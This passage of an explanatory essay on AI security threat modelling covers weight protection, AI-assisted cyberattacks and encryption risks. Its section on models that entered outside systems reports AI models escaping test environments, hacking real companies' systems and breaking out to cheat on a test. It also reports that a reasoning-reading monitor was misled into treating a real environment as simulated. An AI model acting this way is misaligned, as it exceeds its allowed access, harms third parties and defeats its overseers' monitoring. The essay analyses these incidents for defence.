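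RAND makes no such exception. SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, including those whose work brings them close to the weights, so a company could fully meet Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3 standard and still fall short of SL3.

There is a case for Anthropic's narrower promise. People who maintain the systems that run a model need powerful access, and a company that claimed it could stop all of them would probably be overstating its abilities. They are also still subject to two-person approval and traffic limits. How much the exclusion matters depends largely on how many people it covers. If 20 employees have this kind of access, the gap is small and the company can watch it closely, but if 1,000 do, the promise leaves out much of the insider problem. Anthropic said in August that it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold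 weights or customer data. Outsiders could judge the size of the gap better from a published headcount than from the word "sophisticated".

### Should companies spend more, or be required to?

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI companies could do much more and that governments should require it (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Rosen wants the US government to help companies by giving them classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team argues that the problem can be solved but companies are not yet on course to do so.

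The economic argument for a security requirement is that a developer suffers only part of the harm from a theft. It loses its lead over rivals, which gives it a strong reason to protect the weights. But if the thief uses the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the harm, and the developer has less reason to prevent that. Competition makes this worse, because a company that pays for SL4 while its rivals stay at SL3 may fall behind them.

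Anthropic gives a version of this argument in its current policy, which took effect in July 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current one separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, on the grounds that the total risk depends on several developers. Critics can fairly reply that every company could use this reasoning to wait for the others. A legal requirement would remove that excuse, at least in the country that imposed it.

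Governments have so far concentrated on disclosure. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. California's law, as passed in 2025, covers how developers secure unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders, but it doesn't set a security level they must reach.

A law requiring SL5 today would set a standard that RAND considered unachievable two years ago, and a law that copied RAND's lists could quickly go out of date. A more practical first step would be to require an assessment by independent experts with access to the company's internal systems. This would also settle the argument about the December ratings, which neither side can now settle in public.

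### Would SL4 or SL5 slow research too much?

Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, and that these measures could slow AI model development. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures of this kind, over both their cost and their benefit.

Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Suppose that each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or letting somebody else in. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 63 per cent. With 30, it is about 3 per cent. The example is invented, and an attacker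 who knows that only 30 people have access can concentrate on them, but it shows why some experts want the number to be so small.

Restricted interfaces could make it less disruptive to cut the number of people with direct access to a model's weights. Hundreds of researchers could keep testing and adjusting the model without being able to copy it, as long as the interface supports their work. It will not support all of it, because researchers who study a model's internal calculations may need to look at the weights in ways nobody planned for.

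Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how much a smaller improvement disrupts a company's other work. From April 2026 it redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers from training models to security and safeguards, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, but the company still placed capable states out of scope in August.

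On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a slower schedule for security, contrary to the assumption in some of the more pessimistic arguments that no company would. Because the delay was also for alignment, it does not show how much delay SL4 alone would require.

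Some of the work also takes longer than any pause. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may one day need the top levels to plan now for buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, even if these would take years to finish. A company can start on them without slowing its current research much. If it waits until a model clearly needs SL4, it may have to choose between stopping work and running the model without adequate protection.

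### Is secrecy worth its price when rivals publish weights?

Expensive protection seems pointless if a thief can download a model almost as good as the protected one. The blogger who summarised Anthropic's August document makes a similar complaint, that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only while GLM 5.3, which the blogger considers equally capable, is freely available. That comparison is one person's opinion, but the objection doesn't require the models to be equal. Even if published models are some months behind, secrecy only delays attackers in getting similar abilities.

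The delay can still be valuable. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, six months of restricted access gives defenders time to find and repair many of those flaws first. If someone steals the weights at the beginning of that period, defenders lose their head start. A rival could also use the stolen model as a base for its next one sooner than if it had waited for a published model, and a state might get a model that nobody had announced.

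This reply is a much stronger argument for protecting the newest and most capable models than for protecting everything. Once published models match an older model, its developer can reasonably relax the controls on it and spend the money elsewhere. The reply also weakens the case for SL5 if the lead over published models is short, because a company would accept years of inconvenience to protect each model for only a few months.

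In its August document, Anthropic argued that stealing model weights will become more attractive as developers make distillation harder and check their customers more carefully. Published models reduce the incentive to steal, since an attacker who can download a good enough model has less reason to risk a break-in. Which effect is larger probably depends on the attacker. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards can use a published one, but an intelligence service that wants the best model in the world has to steal it.

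## Why a threat model must be kept up to date

A developer may be right to spend heavily on guarding its weights this year, but the same spending could be wasteful next year if published models have caught up. The accounting firm's list of nine threats will also become outdated, because its owners wrote it for one agent, one provider and the attackers they knew about at the time.

The argument for regular updating has four steps:

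1. A threat model's conclusions hold only while its assumptions about the system, its assets, its attackers and the known attacks are true.
2. All of these change.
3. Often nobody announces the change.
4. Owners therefore need reviews on fixed dates, which can catch changes nobody told them about, and extra reviews after certain events, so that they can respond quickly to the changes they do hear about.

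Some conclusions in a threat model depend on more assumptions than others. For example, a firm's payment tool pays only accounts on an approved list, which protects the firm whatever the attacker's budget. But the firm's belief that no fraudster would spend $5,000 to bribe an employee depends entirely on what fraudsters can earn, so it needs checking more often.

A threat model can become outdated as a system grows, even without an attack. In early April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its staff were running autonomous agents on a scale that its traditional access control and monitoring were not built for, and its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

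### Attackers who can now do more

In a September 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that AI had largely closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed hackers and individuals. The report's examples came from accounts Anthropic had banned.

| Who ran the operation | What they did with AI's help |
|---|---|
| A suspected Russian state espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations and had agents rewrite its malware whenever a security product detected it |
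| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, using stolen API keys to run the AI |

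The rewritten malware shows how a control can lose its value. Security products recognise known malware partly by its signature, a pattern in its code. The attackers used to have to rebuild their tools by hand after each new signature, which cost them time and money. The Russian group's agents watched for detections, changed the malware and tested it again until no product recognised it. A company that still counts on signatures to slow such a group down may be relying on an outdated assumption.

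In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a "well-resourced, professionally coordinated" operation that targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. Within ten months, Anthropic saw the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. The hacktivist who had 14 successes wasn't necessarily more skilled than the earlier group, because political parties' websites may be much easier to break into.

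Anthropic chose its most notable cases and could see only attackers who used Claude, so we can't tell from its report how common such operations are. The report also doesn't compare these attackers with similar ones who didn't use AI. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the stolen data. AI made familiar attacks easier to carry out, but none of the operations depended on a technique new to defenders. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

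### The Hacktron break-in

Attackers can also improve from one month to the next. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that three researchers in India from Hacktron, a small security firm, had broken into OpenAI. They were working under a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to find and report flaws. They used Claude to exploit a flaw in a forum and combined that flaw with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, a login that opens many systems at once. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that they reached internal systems in under 72 hours.

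*White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* (Collins, 2026) explains that the researchers struggled to exploit the flaw with an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 but succeeded after Anthropic released Opus 5. If OpenAI had tested the flaw with the older model, it might reasonably have concluded that the flaw was hard to exploit, and a rival's new model would then have made that conclusion wrong.

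Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, treats the case as a sign of how quickly AI is reducing the skill needed for sophisticated hacking. That is a fair reading, but the three researchers were professionals who knew what to ask for, so the case is little evidence of what an amateur could do with the same model. Reaching internal systems is also some way short of copying a model's weights.

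An earlier Hacktron project gives a rough idea of the cost. According to VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*, Hacktron's technology chief spent about a week, 20 hours of hands-on guidance and $2,283 building a working attack on an outdated version of Chrome's engine. The $2,283 probably covers the model's fees and not the expert's time, since the work used 2.3 billion tokens, which comes to about a dollar per million. The target was nine major versions behind the current browser, which made the job much easier.

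### What headcount and budget still measure

RAND sorts attackers into categories, OC1 to OC5, based largely on their people, time and money. A description such as "ten experienced professionals for several months" also served as an estimate of how much work a group could do. If one person with a set of AI agents can do much of that work, defenders can no longer use the category to predict what an attacker can achieve, even though it still describes the attacker's resources correctly.

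This is a reason to revise RAND's 2024 feasibility scores more than to abandon the categories. Scores for routes that mainly require skilled labour, such as searching for software flaws or working through stolen data, are the most likely to be out of date. AI helps much less with placing a spy in a job, entering a guarded building or using a government's legal powers. States have therefore probably lost more of their lead in hacking than in human spying, and a developer would be wrong to relax its defences against insiders on the grounds that every attacker now has a state's capabilities.

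A developer could also record which AI models each kind of attacker can use. Two criminals with the same budget may have very different abilities if one has a stolen API key and the other has only a small open model. A stolen key also hides the attacker, because the activity appears under the victim's name. The accounting firm's key to its AI provider is therefore an asset, though the firm probably wouldn't have listed it two years ago.

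Technical skill has also become a poor clue to who is behind an attack, so investigators can no longer assume that a state wrote a piece of polished malware. In a study of 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for orchestration, meaning how well they made AI and other tools work together, rather than for technical skill.

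### Models that entered outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a closed test environment and hacked into the model hub Hugging Face. They did so to cheat on the test, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Anthropic then searched its records and found four cases in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case involving Claude in August. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had done the same during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

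In Anthropic's four cases, the testers had asked the models to attack fictional targets and told them they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller analysis, it also blamed the models, which had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions and no goals beyond the task.

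No hostile person directed any of these models. A threat model that began with a list of adversaries had no obvious place for them, because it listed AI models as assets to protect. This omission matters more to developers than to the victims. A company can keep intruders out without knowing whether they are people, but a developer's test environment has to stop the model from getting out as well as stop outsiders from getting in. Anthropic now lists its own models hacking out of its systems as a risk, alongside the theft of weights.

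Developers already had concepts that covered the problem but had not applied them to their own tests. Many of NIST's definitions of a threat include accidents, and a designer who followed Rescorla's advice to treat the model as malicious would have taken the right precautions.

The threat remains in newer models. Anthropic simulated part of one incident, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The simulation was designed to provoke this behaviour, so these rates do not predict how often it would occur in ordinary work.

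### Encryption and the life of a secret

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

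Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which methods are affected. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites and sign software, but did not say that anyone had broken them. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid and agreed that it posed no immediate threat.

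The warning changes which assets a company has to worry about today. The NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Suppose the accounting firm sends encrypted backups over the internet, its clients' records must stay secret for ten years, and changing the encryption would take two years. A record sent on the last day before the change must stay secret until twelve years from now. The old encryption has to hold until then, because the firm cannot recall a copy that has already been made. Secrets that lose their value quickly, such as the weights of a model that published models will soon match, are at much less risk from being unlocked later.

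Deadlines have also moved. In June 2026, a US executive order gave federal agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Agencies had until 2031 for digital signatures and until 2035 for everything else. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to switch their systems by mid-2027. A threat model written that summer with a 2030 deadline for encryption would have needed a review by December.

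The replacements may also change. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the newer standards. Independent cryptographers noted that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The joint statement described the December weaknesses as unrelated. The NSA's advice to build in "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one method for another quickly, makes sense whichever method proves weak next.

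### Changes that nobody announces

An owner who waits for news before reviewing a threat model will miss some changes for months. One of the Anthropic incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it traced the earliest to April and said that neither it nor the affected companies had known about them, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that two of the three affected organisations told Anthropic they had not detected the activity.

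Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 test records but overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. After finding a fourth incident in that set, it scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The companies had a better reason for keeping the encryption weaknesses secret, since publishing them immediately could have helped attackers. They therefore told the US government first, and they still have not published their methods. During the months when the weaknesses were secret, nobody outside a small group could have updated a threat model to include them.

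Reviews on fixed dates limit how long an unannounced change can go unexamined. If changes come at random times, a yearly review reaches each one after six months on average, and a quarterly review after about six weeks. A review triggered by an event can start the same day, but only if somebody notices the event. A scheduled review can also miss a hidden change, so it has to include new tests, not just a rereading of the old document.

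### Keeping the model current

The cheapest improvement is to write down each assumption with its date and what would make it false. The accounting firm might begin like this:

| Assumption, December 2026 | What would make it false | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach only the mail system, the model's provider and the bank | A new tool or connection | Before each change |
| The model resists most hostile letters | A new model version, or a newly published attack | At each release |
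| Fraudsters won't pay $5,000 to rob a firm this size | A costly fraud against a similar firm | Every quarter |
| Nobody can read a copied backup | A warning about the encryption method | Every year, and after any warning |

Under the last column, a new tool, model or incident triggers a review. A new model deserves attention even if the firm doesn't use it, since attackers may. The Hacktron case suggests that larger companies should keep a list of attacks their testers could not complete and retry them when a stronger model comes out.

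Attack tests also need repeating when the system seems unchanged, because a setting can be wrong the next time the system is used. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and with no internet connection. The prompts should tell the model what it must not do, such as use the internet, rather than say that it has no access, because that may be false.

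Shared incident reports can prompt other developers to act quickly. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to conduct a search and publish its own disclosure nine days later. Anthropic also learned that it needed to strengthen the test environment itself, because OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed one through an unknown flaw. Without OpenAI's report, Anthropic might have kept relying mainly on correct settings.

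A company should also remove controls that no longer work, or stop relying on them. Anthropic removed old infrastructure configurations, and the NSA advises removing unapproved encryption. Malware signatures still stop attackers who reuse old tools, so the accounting firm should keep its antivirus software but not list it as the main defence against a capable group. It should check its monitors too. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents, one type that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

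### Do lasting principles matter more?

Many security specialists would rather see a company apply least privilege properly than follow every new attack. The events of 2026 support this view. The operations in Anthropic's misuse report relied on stolen credentials, unpatched equipment and phishing, all of which defenders have known about for decades. Anthropic also believes its own four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

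But somebody still has to know where to apply the principles. Anthropic spent the spring of 2026 strengthening isolation and access controls across the company, and later admitted that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The principle was right, but Anthropic applied it using an out-of-date picture of its own system. For most organisations, updating their picture of their own systems is a better use of time than studying the latest attack.

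### When reviews become paperwork

If a twelve-person firm reviewed its threat model after every monthly release of MITRE ATLAS, staff would soon be updating only the dates, and nobody would read the document. With three people each spending three hours a month, the reviews would take 108 staff hours a year, many of them during filing season.

Too many warnings, like too many approval requests, can overwhelm reviewers. Anthropic saw this in a different kind of review, of the exercises used to train its models. By spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than staff could handle them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms. The company had to freeze changes for about a month while it rebuilt the process.

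The objection is a good reason to keep the list of triggers short and give each trigger an owner. A new tool that can send data out of the firm should start a review, but a new academic attack on image classifiers should not. Reviews can also be brief when little has changed. If the only change is a new model version, the firm can repeat its tests and leave its other assumptions until the next scheduled review. If several reviews in a row change no decisions, the firm can reasonably hold them less often.

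### The cost of hurried patches

The most serious objection is that rapid change can break things. In November 2026, technology outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, among others. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Within three weeks of its outage, the NSA was urging others to speed up a much larger change to their encryption.

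How soon to install a patch depends partly on how quickly attackers are likely to exploit the flaw it fixes. Suppose that installing a patch immediately has a 1 per cent chance of causing an outage, and that waiting three days for others to find faults in the patch reduces this to 0.2 per cent. If attackers have a 0.1 per cent chance per day of exploiting the flaw, waiting adds about 0.3 percentage points to the risk of a break-in. Patching at once is worthwhile only if a break-in would cost more than about 2.7 times as much as an outage. If AI helps attackers raise their daily chance to 1 per cent, patching at once is better even if a break-in would cost only a third as much as an outage.

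These figures are invented, but they show why AI makes delaying a patch more dangerous, while rushing one is still risky. A company can reduce both risks by installing the patch on a few machines first, keeping a tested way to reverse it, and shutting off the vulnerable service in the meantime if the company can do without it. It can also patch internet-facing systems before others. Some changes need to start early because mistakes take a long time to correct. The NSA warned that organisations buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection may later have to replace the hardware at great cost.

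### Which parts age fastest

| Part of the threat model | How long it tends to last | What usually changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rates, malware signatures, software versions | Weeks to months | A new model, patch or attack technique |
| Estimates of what an attack costs and who can carry it out | Months | Cheaper or more capable AI |
| The system diagram and the agent's permissions | Until the next change to the system | A new tool, supplier or shortcut by staff |
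| Encryption methods | Usually many years | A mathematical discovery |
| The main assets and the attackers' motives | Years | A new line of business, or a new use for stolen material |
| Principles such as least privilege and checking through a second channel | Decades | Very little so far |

The firm could check the first three rows at its quarterly reviews and whenever a trigger occurs, and the rest once a year. The yearly check should still be thorough. Encryption would have seemed one of the safest entries in the table until December 2026, even though the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning already existed.
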